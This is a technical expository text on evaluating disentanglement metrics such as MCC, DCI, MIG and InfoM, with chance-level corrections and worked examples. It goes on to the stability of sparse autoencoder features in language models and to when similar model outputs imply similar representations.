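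Someone without labels can still examine a recurring dimension by decoding a traversal and checking whether more than one property changes. This check revealed the mixture of pose and colour on cars3d. However, the person checking must already regard pose and colour as separate properties, and that knowledge is a form of supervision.

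## Checking a score before trusting it

A disentanglement score depends on the representation, but also on the number of samples, the number of latent dimensions and the relations between the factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) measured these effects without any training. They drew factor values at random and turned them into codes with formulas they chose, such as a rescaling, a linear mixture or pure noise. Since they knew exactly how entangled each code was, they could attribute any wrong score to the metric. Most of their tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

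They concentrated on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the D score of DCI, and the $R^2$ of a predictor trained on the whole code. They based this choice on a survey of 62 publications from 2020 to 2025 in causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that study when a model can provably recover its factors. MCC was the main metric in 25 of the publications, $R^2$ in nine and DCI in two. None used MIG. The tests of MIG and InfoMEC are therefore mostly in the paper's appendix.

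| Test | MCC | D score of DCI | MIG and InfoMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code, few samples | far above 0 | somewhat above 0 | above 0 |
| Perfect code, correlated factors | 1 | can fall | MIG falls |
| Entangled code, correlated factors | rises towards 1 | near 0 | InfoM low |
| Perfect code for only some of the factors | 1 | falls | fall |
| Entangled code, many surplus dimensions | rises | rises | not discussed |
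| Each factor spread over its own group of dimensions | falls | near 1 | fall |

Joshi and colleagues did not test stochastic encoders or discrete factors, so their numbers don't apply to codes sampled from a VAE's posteriors or to labels such as shape. Failures that follow from a metric's formula will also occur in those cases, though.

### Scores that noise can earn

A null encoder returns random numbers unrelated to the data, so a good metric should score it near 0. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, its MCC was 0.83. That test had as many latent dimensions as factors and twice as many samples as dimensions.

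MCC matches each factor with the dimension that correlates best with it. With $n$ samples, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated dimension is not exactly 0 but scatters around it with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best of $m$ such correlations is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

Joshi and colleagues' own formula contradicts their conclusion that the ratio $m/n$ governs the inflation and that MCC is unreliable whenever the ratio is 0.1 or more.

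| Dimensions $m$ | Samples $n$ | Ratio $m/n$ | Expected MCC of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 10 | 0.20 |

The floor depends mostly on the number of samples, and on the number of dimensions only through its logarithm. At a fixed ratio the floor falls as the sample grows, and the code with a ratio of 10 has a much lower floor than the one with a ratio of 1. The ratio looked decisive because the comparison of formula and experiment kept $m$ at 10 in the formula and varied only $n$, from 100 down to 10. The tests also showed that the scores hardly changed with the number of factors, which the formula predicts because it doesn't contain that number.

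The formula also gives values that are too low for very small samples. At a ratio of 0.5 it never exceeds 0.61 for any $m$, so the score of 0.83 can only have come from a handful of samples. Getting the floor below 0.05 takes about 1,800 samples for ten dimensions and about 6,700 for 4,096 dimensions.

Some metrics score noise above zero even when there is plenty of data. Carbonneau and colleagues tested noise with eight factors, eight dimensions and 20,000 samples, and the lasso version of DCI still gave it more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. A lasso trained on noise keeps a few tiny weights. DCI then rescales them to add up to 1, so accidental differences between them look like structure.

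InfoM and InfoC also use shares, so they have the same weakness. Suppose a dimension of pure noise has estimated factor-normalised information of 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001 for three factors. The largest entry is two thirds of the total, which InfoM rescales to 0.5. The gap that MIG-sup uses would be 0.003. Hsu and colleagues' rule for leaving out inactive dimensions doesn't help, because it is based on a dimension's range, and noise can have a wide range.

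The obvious precaution is to report the model's score next to that of a random code with the same $m$, $n$ and number of factors. Shuffling the labels is often better than generating a random code, because it breaks the link with the factors but keeps the model's codes, whatever their distribution. $R^2$ measured on held-out samples stayed near 0 for noise in all of Joshi and colleagues' tests, so it is a useful second check on whether the code contains any information about the factors.

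### Chance agreement between groupings

The NMI between two clusterings also has a chance level. If we sort the eight pictures of the toy dataset into four pairs at random, the sorting shares at least 1 bit with the four colour groups, plus a quarter of a bit for each pair whose pictures have the same colour. The average is 1.14 bits, which gives an average NMI of 0.57. The grouping by shape and warmth shares exactly 1 bit with colour, so its NMI is 0.5, below the chance average.

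Vinh, Epps and Bailey proposed a correction for this in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. It subtracts the mutual information expected by chance, $E$, from the measured value and from the value of a perfect match:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{I(U;V) - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(U)+H(V)\big] - E}$$

A random sorting now scores 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1. Shape-and-warmth scores $(1 - 1.14)/(2 - 1.14) = -0.17$, slightly worse than a random sorting. That comparison is valid only if the eight pictures are a small sample from a larger population. With 100 copies of each picture, a random sorting into four equal groups would share about 0.008 bits with colour, and the adjusted score would be 0.50, almost the same as the NMI.

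$E$ depends on what counts as random. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) explain in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that the usual choice is to average over all groupings with the same group sizes as the one being scored. They illustrate the need for a correction with an algorithm that puts every object in its own group. Its output is useless, yet it has the highest possible mutual information with any set of true labels. Shuffling it still leaves every object in its own group, so $E$ equals the measured value and the adjusted score is 0.

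Jerdee and colleagues prefer a different correction, the reduced mutual information. They treat mutual information as the number of bits saved when sending the true labels to someone who already has the other grouping. To use that grouping, the recipient also needs the table of counts that relates the two, and the standard formula leaves out the bits needed to send it. Counting those bits also brings the useless grouping down to 0. When they ran popular algorithms for finding communities in networks, the standard measure wrongly favoured those that found too many communities. Researchers have not settled on one adjusted score. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016) remark in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that guidance is so sparse that people often report two of them.

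Chance agreement also affects comparisons between latent dimensions of different models. Murphy and colleagues' fingerprints use 1,000 images, and when posteriors are narrow, comparing two fingerprints amounts to counting how many images fall into each combination of groups. Two unrelated dimensions that each sort the images into 8 equal groups share about 0.04 bits by chance, which gives an NMI of 0.01. With 32 groups each, they share about 0.8 bits, and the NMI is 0.16. Unrelated dimensions that carry a lot of information can therefore look slightly similar. Shuffling the order of the images in one fingerprint and recomputing the NMI gives the chance level and takes very little compute.

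### Correlated factors

Correlation between factors can raise the score of an entangled code or lower the score of a perfect one, depending on the metric.

MCC is the metric that rewards entangled codes. Suppose two factors have a correlation of $\rho$, and a code mixes them as $z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$ and $0.5\,z_1 + z_2$. The correlation of each dimension with its best factor, and so the MCC, is

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

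| Correlation between the factors | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC of the same mixed code | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Correlation between the factors can raise the MCC without any change in the code. If the factors are nearly the same variable, any mixture of them correlates strongly with both, and the MCC approaches 1. Joshi and colleagues saw scores of up to 0.97 for entangled codes.

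They state the result for every linear mixture, but they derive it only for symmetric ones like this. It fails for the 45-degree turn, where one of the turned coordinates is the difference between the two factors. When the factors are strongly correlated, that difference is only weakly correlated with either of them. The MCC of that code is 0.71 for independent factors and 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9, and it falls toward 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. So correlation makes MCC hard to interpret, but doesn't always inflate it.

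The D score stayed near 0 for mixed codes regardless of the correlation, even when the mixing was mild. Joshi and colleagues count this against the score because a linear rule could still recover the factors from those codes, but a value near 0 is correct as a measure of modularity.

Information-based scores fail in the opposite direction, by marking down perfect codes. With five or more factors and a code that kept each in its own dimension, MIG fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. The toy dataset without its two cool discs shows how this happens. Give the six remaining pictures a code with one dimension for shape and one for colour. Shape and colour now share 0.25 bits, so each dimension has some information about the other factor:

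| Latent dimension | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Shape | 0.13 | 1.00 |

This gives a MIG of 0.80 and an InfoM of 0.67, even though no better code for these two factors is possible. The shortfall comes from the formulas, so using a VAE's posteriors would not prevent it.

Scoring the labels themselves as a code gives the highest attainable score. A model with an InfoM of 0.6 on this dataset would be close to the ceiling of 0.67. If there are enough labelled images, a cleaner option is an evaluation set in which every combination of factor values is equally common. Correlation doesn't affect $R^2$ in this way, but $R^2$ can't be used to distinguish a rotated code from an aligned one, so it can supplement a modularity score but not replace it.

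### Factors missing from the code or from the labels

If the data has ten factors and a code perfectly represents only one of them, its MCC is 1.0, because MCC averages over matched pairs and there is only one pair to match. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC stayed at 1.0 however many factors the code retained, while $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number retained, to about 0.5 when half were gone.

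Their paper gives two different accounts of the D score of DCI. According to the caption of its first figure, D indicates perfect disentanglement even when nine of the ten factors are lost, and the appendix proves that D tends to 1 as the sample grows. But in the experiments, which use 1,000 samples, D declines steadily as factors disappear, and this measured result is the one to rely on.

The mismatch probably arises because the proof assumes that every dimension has an importance of about 0 for a lost factor. Under DCI's usual rescaling, the importances for a lost factor still sum to 1, although they are meaningless. If they are spread evenly over the dimensions, D is 0.86 with nine of ten factors retained, 0.35 with five and 0 with one. An implementation without the rescaling would match the proposition, so anyone who reports D should say whether they rescaled.

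MIG and the other information-based scores also fell as factors disappeared. MIG's formula implies this drop, because a lost factor contributes a gap of 0. InfoM averages over dimensions, so a code with a single pure dimension would score 1, apart from estimation noise. Of InfoM and InfoE, only InfoE would reveal the missing factors.

Leaving a factor out of a code is harmless if the other factors determine it. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a resistor whose resistance depends only on its temperature, so a code that holds the temperature does not also need to hold the resistance. $R^2$ and D correctly stayed near 1 in this case, while the information-based scores wrongly fell. No metric passed the harder version, in which two factors jointly determine a third, as current and resistance determine voltage.

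Labels can also be incomplete, and for real data they nearly always are. Carbonneau and colleagues tested the metrics on a perfect code for eight factors, providing labels for fewer and fewer of them. DCI and MIG kept their perfect scores, but MIG-sup and the modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer dropped, because they average over all dimensions, including those that encode unlabelled factors. InfoM has the same problem, because a dimension for an unlabelled factor contains nothing about the labelled ones, so its row in the table is estimation noise and its share is arbitrary.

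Averaging hides both incomplete codes and incomplete labels. A table with one row per dimension, in bits and before any rescaling, shows which dimensions are nearly empty. A separate $R^2$ or InfoE for each factor shows which factors the code has lost.

### More dimensions than factors

Extra dimensions can raise the score of an entangled code. Joshi and colleagues made codes in which every dimension was a linear mixture of all five factors. The D score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was just as entangled.

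The paper doesn't explain the rise, but there is a plausible geometric reason. Each mixture is a direction in the five-dimensional space of factors. If the directions are random, the best of eight typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with a given factor, and the best of fifty about 0.90. A predictor trained on fifty dimensions can use the few that lie close to a factor and ignore the rest, and D gives almost no weight to the dimensions that the predictor ignores. The score is defensible for someone who wants a few usable dimensions, but it is wrong as a description of the whole code, because nearly all of the code's dimensions are mixed.

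Surplus dimensions can also lower a good code's scores. When each factor had its own group of dimensions, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten. No single dimension in such a group correlates well with the factor, though the group determines it exactly. The information-based scores declined similarly, but D stayed near 1. This disagreement is legitimate because the code is modular but not compact.

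With two dimensions per factor, 20 factors and 1,600 samples, D and MCC still separated the entangled codes from the others. The problem grows with the number of extra dimensions, so the models being compared should have the same number of dimensions. If they can't, scoring a random linear mixture of the labels with as many dimensions as the model shows what an entangled code of that size would get.

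### Information that no single dimension holds

Any score that starts from a table of dimensions against factors can miss information that only a combination of dimensions reveals. For example, the four warm pictures differ in shape and lightness. Suppose $Z_1$ records whether a picture is light or dark, and $Z_2$ records whether it belongs to the group "light disc or dark square". Neither dimension alone holds any information about shape, but together they determine it by an exclusive-or, since a light picture in the group must be a disc and a dark one must be a square. The table's column for shape therefore contains only zeros. InfoE also misses the shape, because a linear predictor can't read it from the two dimensions.

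Partial information decomposition describes such cases. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, split what two variables know about a factor $Y$ into four parts, none of which can be negative:

$$I(Y;Z_1,Z_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + C$$

The redundant information $R$ is available from either variable. The unique information $U_1$ is available only from $Z_1$, and $U_2$ only from $Z_2$. The complementary information $C$ is available only from both variables together. Therefore, $I(Y;Z_1) = R + U_1$ and $I(Y;Z_2) = R + U_2$.

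These are three equations for four unknowns, and researchers don't agree on a fourth. Tokui and Sato therefore calculate ranges that hold under any definition. With $D = I(Y;Z_1) + I(Y;Z_2) - I(Y;Z_1,Z_2)$, the range for the complementary part is

$$\max(0, -D) \;\le\; C \;\le\; \min\big(I(Y;Z_1),\, I(Y;Z_2)\big) - D$$

In the exclusive-or code, $D = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The lower and upper bounds on $C$ are then both 1 bit, so $C$ is exactly 1 bit. Two identical copies of shape give $D = 1$, so the redundant part is exactly 1 bit. The ranges are wider after the 45-degree turn. Each coordinate has half a bit about shape and the two together have 1 bit, so $D = 0$, and each of the three kinds of information could be anything from 0 to half a bit.

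To score a code with many dimensions, Tokui and Sato take one dimension as $Z_1$ and all the others together as $Z_2$. Their metric, UniBound, uses the smallest amount of unique information that the ranges allow:

$$\text{UniBound} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(Y_k)} \max_j \Big[I(Y_k;Z_j) - I(Y_k;Z_{\text{others}})\Big]_+$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with 0. MIG subtracts the information in the second-best single dimension instead of the information in all the other dimensions. It can therefore overlook a second copy of the factors that is spread over many dimensions. Tokui and Sato calculated both scores for a disentangled code of five Gaussian factors with a little noise, plus a rotated copy of that code. As they made the copy stronger, UniBound fell to 0, while MIG kept 90% of its original value.

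They also applied the method to VAEs trained on dSprites and Shapes3D, using the full posteriors, so this part of the evidence does cover noisy encoders. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it repeated information about a factor across several dimensions. β-TCVAE kept position and scale in separate dimensions, but its information about orientation was mostly complementary. This may be because the dataset's makers chose each shape's zero angle arbitrarily, so a dimension for the angle means little unless the shape is known. They trained each model eight times and kept the best half for each metric, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

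UniBound should not replace a modularity score. It gives 1 to a single dimension that holds every factor, and 0 to a clean code that represents an angle by its sine and cosine, if the two are equally informative about the angle. It is most useful as a warning that the code holds extra copies of a factor despite a high MIG, or that it holds a factor whose column is empty.

### Metrics that rank models differently

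Early evidence on whether metrics agree was fairly reassuring. Locatello and colleagues compared six metrics on the models from their 2019 study and found that all except Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score had positive rank correlations with one another. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants but mild on the other datasets. MIG and the D score were closely related, as were the metrics introduced with β-VAE and FactorVAE.

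Carbonneau and colleagues found much less agreement between metrics than Locatello and colleagues had. They trained 36 β-VAEs on each of cars3d and smallNORB, with six penalty strengths and six code lengths from 2 to 64, and ranked the models with each metric. The rank correlations were often weak and sometimes negative, so two people tuning the same model with different metrics would have chosen different settings. Locatello and colleagues had fixed the code length at ten. Since metrics respond differently to surplus dimensions, the varying code length may explain part of the difference.

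Carbonneau and colleagues' tests with constructed codes suggest other causes. When they added noise to a perfect code, the information-based scores dropped, although each factor still had its own dimension. DCI barely changed, partly because it is insensitive to noise and partly because it picks up false structure in the noise. When they stretched the dimensions nonlinearly, scores based on equal-width bins also dropped, because most samples fell into the middle bins. A ranking by MIG may therefore reflect how noisy or stretched the codes are.

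In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) used counterexamples to test disentanglement metrics. The FactorVAE metric gave a perfect score of 1 to a code whose three dimensions were each a weighted sum of all three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The β-VAE metric gave 0.997 to a code in which each dimension copied one of two factors at random. Of the five metrics they examined, only MIG passed both of their tests, giving good codes high scores and bad codes low scores, but they tested it only as a measure of compactness.

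The most instructive example has two factors and three dimensions. The first dimension has an amount $a$ of information about one factor, the third has $a$ about the other, and the middle dimension has $b$ about each. The D score is then $a/(a+b)$ and MIG is $|a-b|$, so either score can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.

| $a$ (pure dimensions) | $b$ (mixed dimension) | D score | MIG |
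|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, one dimension contains both factors, so the representation is compact but not modular. In the third, the dimensions are nearly pure but contain almost no information. (The paper's table swaps the two scores in the last row, but its formulas give the values here.) Neither metric is wrong in any row. They measure different properties, and a disagreement between them is a reason to look at the underlying table.

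### A checklist

The list combines advice from Joshi and colleagues and Carbonneau and colleagues with the calculations above.

1. Report the number of samples, dimensions and labelled factors, and whether the factors are independent in the evaluation set.
2. Use at least 1,000 samples. MIG and InfoM were undefined in some tests with 50, and D needed about 500 to settle.
3. Score a null encoder of the same size, or the model's own codes with shuffled labels. For MCC, calculate $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ beforehand to see whether the sample is large enough.
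4. When comparing dimensions across models, shuffle the images of one model to find the NMI that arises by chance.
5. Score the labels as if they were a code. If they don't reach 1, use their score as the ceiling.
6. Print the table of information in bits before rescaling it, and look for rows that are nearly empty.
7. Measure how well the whole code predicts each factor, one factor at a time.
8. Compare only models with equal numbers of dimensions, or include a random mixture of the labels as a control.
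9. If the whole code predicts a factor that no single dimension knows, try a nonlinear predictor on pairs of dimensions, or calculate the complementary information.
10. Report modularity, compactness and explicitness as separate numbers, with the estimator, its settings and any rescaling of importances.
11. Repeat the scoring on several samples of the data and give the spread. If the ranking of two models changes between samples or between metrics for the same property, don't report a winner.

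## Comparing features of large pretrained models

Most of the methods so far suit small VAEs, which have about ten latent dimensions, posteriors given by formulas, and images with known factors. In a language model, each layer outputs a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The same text always gives the same vector, so there is no posterior, and Shannon information can't distinguish whole layers, because nearly every layer gives different inputs different vectors. There is also no agreed list of the factors behind ordinary text. Training fifty copies of a large model to see which dimensions recur costs too much, so researchers usually retrain a smaller model that takes the activations as input.

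### Sparse autoencoders

On the usual view, a single neuron of a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units to compare. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation vector $x$ as a longer list $f$ of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The TopK function, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training leaves the language model fixed and reduces the error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

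Sparsity gives the features preferred axes. If an activation vector is a sum of three dictionary directions, a rotated dictionary would usually need more than three to rebuild it. *Position* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) adapts a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose two dictionaries both rebuild the data perfectly with $k$ active features, and within a dictionary no two such codes give the same vector. If the data include a suitable set of examples, the dictionaries must match, apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem's set has $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary of $d$ features, a number with more than 360 digits when $d = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$. Real SAEs also don't rebuild activations perfectly. The theorem therefore makes agreement between runs plausible, but experiments are needed to measure it.

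### Agreement between training runs

Features have no fixed order, so a comparison starts by pairing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They found the one-to-one pairing of decoder directions between two dictionaries that had the highest average cosine, then did the same with the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

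Song and colleagues pair only the decoder directions and report the mean absolute cosine over all pairs, which is the MCC with a second dictionary in place of the factors. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine with that feature's direction was at least 0.7.

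| Source | Language model | Dictionary size | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% of features shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% of features shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | mean cosine 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | a feature recurs in 75% of runs on average |

The two Pythia results are on different scales, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A mean cosine of 0.80 could come from many different shares of matched features. Song and colleagues also report how many pairs fall in each range of cosine, and those counts together with the mean imply that between half and 83% of the pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold. That is still above 42%, but their test ignores the encoder directions and their dictionary is half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that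 larger dictionaries agree less.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older ReLU type, while Song and colleagues found TopK among the most stable. For each type, Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement over three runs, so their 0.80 is what tuning for consistency can reach, not what to expect from a typical SAE.

The cosine expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. Pythia 160M has 768 activations per layer, and a random direction there has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 others, far below the scores in the table. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues with 8 dimensions and 16 true features, TopK recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. Two unrelated dictionaries of that size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE did little better than chance.

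Separate runs can disagree even when they find the true features. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones. It matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched one another at only 0.77 because the spare features differed from run to run.

More training data also improves agreement, even after reconstruction has largely stopped improving. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstructions were already close to the reference at 5 million. Many of the pairs at small training sizes matched features that had little in common.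 For example, one pair with a middling cosine similarity matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features nearly always recurred across their runs, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to surface forms such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hurt reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

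Although no single unstable feature recurred across runs, the unstable features in one run together spanned nearly the same subspace of the activation space as those in another. Their directions formed different axes within that subspace.

### What matching by direction leaves out

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of just over 45 degrees. If one run's axes were rotated 45 degrees from another's, every feature would have a cosine of 0.71 with its partner and pass the 0.7 threshold.

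A feature's decoder direction shows what the feature adds to the reconstruction, not when it fires. Decoder directions are also comparable only within one activation space, so they can be used to compare two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model, but not dictionaries for different models.

To match features by the information they share, one would run the same text through both SAEs, record whether each feature fires on each token, and compute the NMI of every pair of features from the counts. Whether a feature fires is a yes-or-no variable, so its entropy is finite and small, but it doesn't capture how strongly the feature fires.

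Measuring how much information a group of features in one SAE gives about a feature in another would distinguish features that the first SAE has split from features that it lacks. Suppose one SAE has a feature that fires on all comparatives, which make up 1% of tokens. Another SAE has one feature for comparatives ending in "-er" and one for those with "more", each firing on 0.5% of tokens. A one-to-one pairing matches the broad feature with one narrow feature and leaves the other without a good match. The broad feature has an entropy of 0.081 bits. Each narrow feature gives 0.035 bits of information about it, for an NMI of 0.58, but the two together give all 0.081 bits.

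Rare features would need far more inputs than the 1,000 images that suffice for fingerprints of small VAEs. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens fires about twice in 1,000 tokens and about 1,800 times in a million. With 64 active features per token in each SAE, counting how often features from the two SAEs fire together takes 4,096 additions per token, or about four billion for a million tokens, much less computation than training an SAE takes.

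Very little published work compares the information content of features in large models. Almudévar and Ortega's usable-information scores cover image classifiers, but they compare whole layers. Single features are still usually compared by direction. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares the dictionaries of pruned language models by decoder cosine, again with a main threshold of 0.7. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches features between layers, then uses a language model to judge whether the matched features are similar and measures the loss after swapping one for the other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares text and image models by whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in both. Sparse features agreed more than the activations they came from, especially between text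 and image models.

The closest use of mutual information is in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which measures how much a feature's firing reveals about which of two datasets an input came from. A feature that fires on 90% of inputs from one dataset and 10% from the other gives 0.53 bits of information about the dataset. This measure compares a feature with a label inside one model, so it belongs with the supervised scores.

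### Whether features isolate known concepts

Supervised scores can be applied to text only if someone supplies the factors. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that set the values of four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as news and science). They trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for 382,459 such sentences, and tested them on 1,007 others. In some training sets they made two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often than they would by chance.

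Linear classifiers trained on the labels had a clearly higher MCC than any SAE until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. A classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which concepts to look for.

The SAEs scored high on the DCI-ES measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. The raw activations scored worse, but an SAE has many more dimensions, and extra dimensions alone can raise the disentanglement score. A random dictionary of the same width would be a fairer baseline for that score.

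Mueller and colleagues then tested whether changing a feature would affect only one concept. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated best with it, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used a classifier on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. They define selectivity as the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts.

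Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of SAE, both models and two levels of correlation. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so each unintended effect is on average about half the size of the intended one. At 0.84, each averages roughly 15% of the intended effect. A few features did much better than the average, and the best reached 1.29.

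Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2 \geq 0.98$), so the features hardly interacted, and each moved several concepts by itself. Mueller and colleagues conclude that scores based on correlation don't predict whether a feature can steer one concept without changing others.

Their grammar is much narrower than real text, and setting a feature to five times its highest normal activation is extreme. Even so, the result weakens the practical case for modularity scores in language models, because changing a dimension that holds information about only one factor can affect others. Other researchers have also found that the features that detect a concept are mostly not the ones that control it in the output.

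### What a current tool reports

Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Verse*, present a web and command-line tool, LatentVerse, for people who use pretrained representations, mainly in biomedicine. A user uploads a table of codes with labels and gets back a report. Its disentanglement test gives four scores:

- DCI and MIG.
- SAP, which is like MIG but takes the gap in how well single dimensions predict a factor.
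- Total correlation, a measure of dependence between dimensions, which the tool calculates as if the dimensions were Gaussian.

The mutual information comes from a nearest-neighbour estimator with $k = 3$, the value that Hsu and colleagues chose. A separate test clusters the codes and measures the NMI between the clusters and the labels.

On simulated codes with 64 dimensions and 5,000 samples, the scores changed as expected. NMI fell from 1.0000 for well-separated clusters to 0.0007 for codes without clusters, and DCI, MIG and SAP fell as information about the label spread over more dimensions.

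Alafrange and colleagues also applied the tool to representations of heart recordings (ECGs) and heart scans from UK Biobank. The ECG representation concentrated the information about the PQ interval, a timing measure in the heartbeat, in fewer dimensions than the scan representation did. This result concerns only compactness, because a test with one label cannot measure whether a dimension mixes several factors.

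The paper describes random baselines for the classifiers but not for the disentanglement scores, so it's hard to know how a null encoder of the same size would score. Comparing two models' reports also shows only how much information each has about a label, not whether they have the same information.

Three researchers tried the tool. One said that its reports "take some trust that the tool correctly generated the answers." Another wasn't sure whether the groups in one plot were clusters or labels. The developers have since added a panel that shows how the tool computed each score.

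### Similar outputs, dissimilar representations

Comparing the outputs of two models is much easier than comparing their representations, so it would be convenient if similar outputs implied similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for models that choose among labels, or among next tokens, with the rule

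$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's last representation of the input and $g(y)$ is the vector for label $y$. If two models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

This fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose one model gives a picture 99.9% for "cat", 0.09% for "dog" and 0.01% for "spaceship", and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.0025 bits because both unlikely labels have such low probabilities, but the first model places the picture nearer to dogs and the second nearer to spaceships.

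Nielsen and colleagues build pairs of models by rearranging the clusters of one model's representations and the matching label vectors, so that every input keeps its most likely label but has different neighbours. Then they lengthen the label vectors, which pushes the probabilities of the other labels towards zero. In a simulation, this reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two spaces, never exceeded 0.001.

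Real training can produce similar rearrangements. One network trained on CIFAR-10 images placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This pair shows that networks can perform equally well without having similar representations. It doesn't show that this can happen when their outputs are nearly identical, because the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.13.

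Nielsen and colleagues define another distance that does bound the difference. It compares how the log-probabilities of the labels vary, and gives unlikely labels as much say as likely ones. The bound was too loose to tell them anything about the CIFAR-10 networks. The same group's next paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance. The logits $u(x)$ are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ for all labels, shifted to average zero, and

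$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2, \qquad \text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of their $m$ main directions. For the cat picture, the logit distance between the two models is 3.1, although the KL divergence is close to zero.

A small KL divergence limits the logit distance only if every label has probability at least some $\tau > 0$, and then only up to a factor of $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

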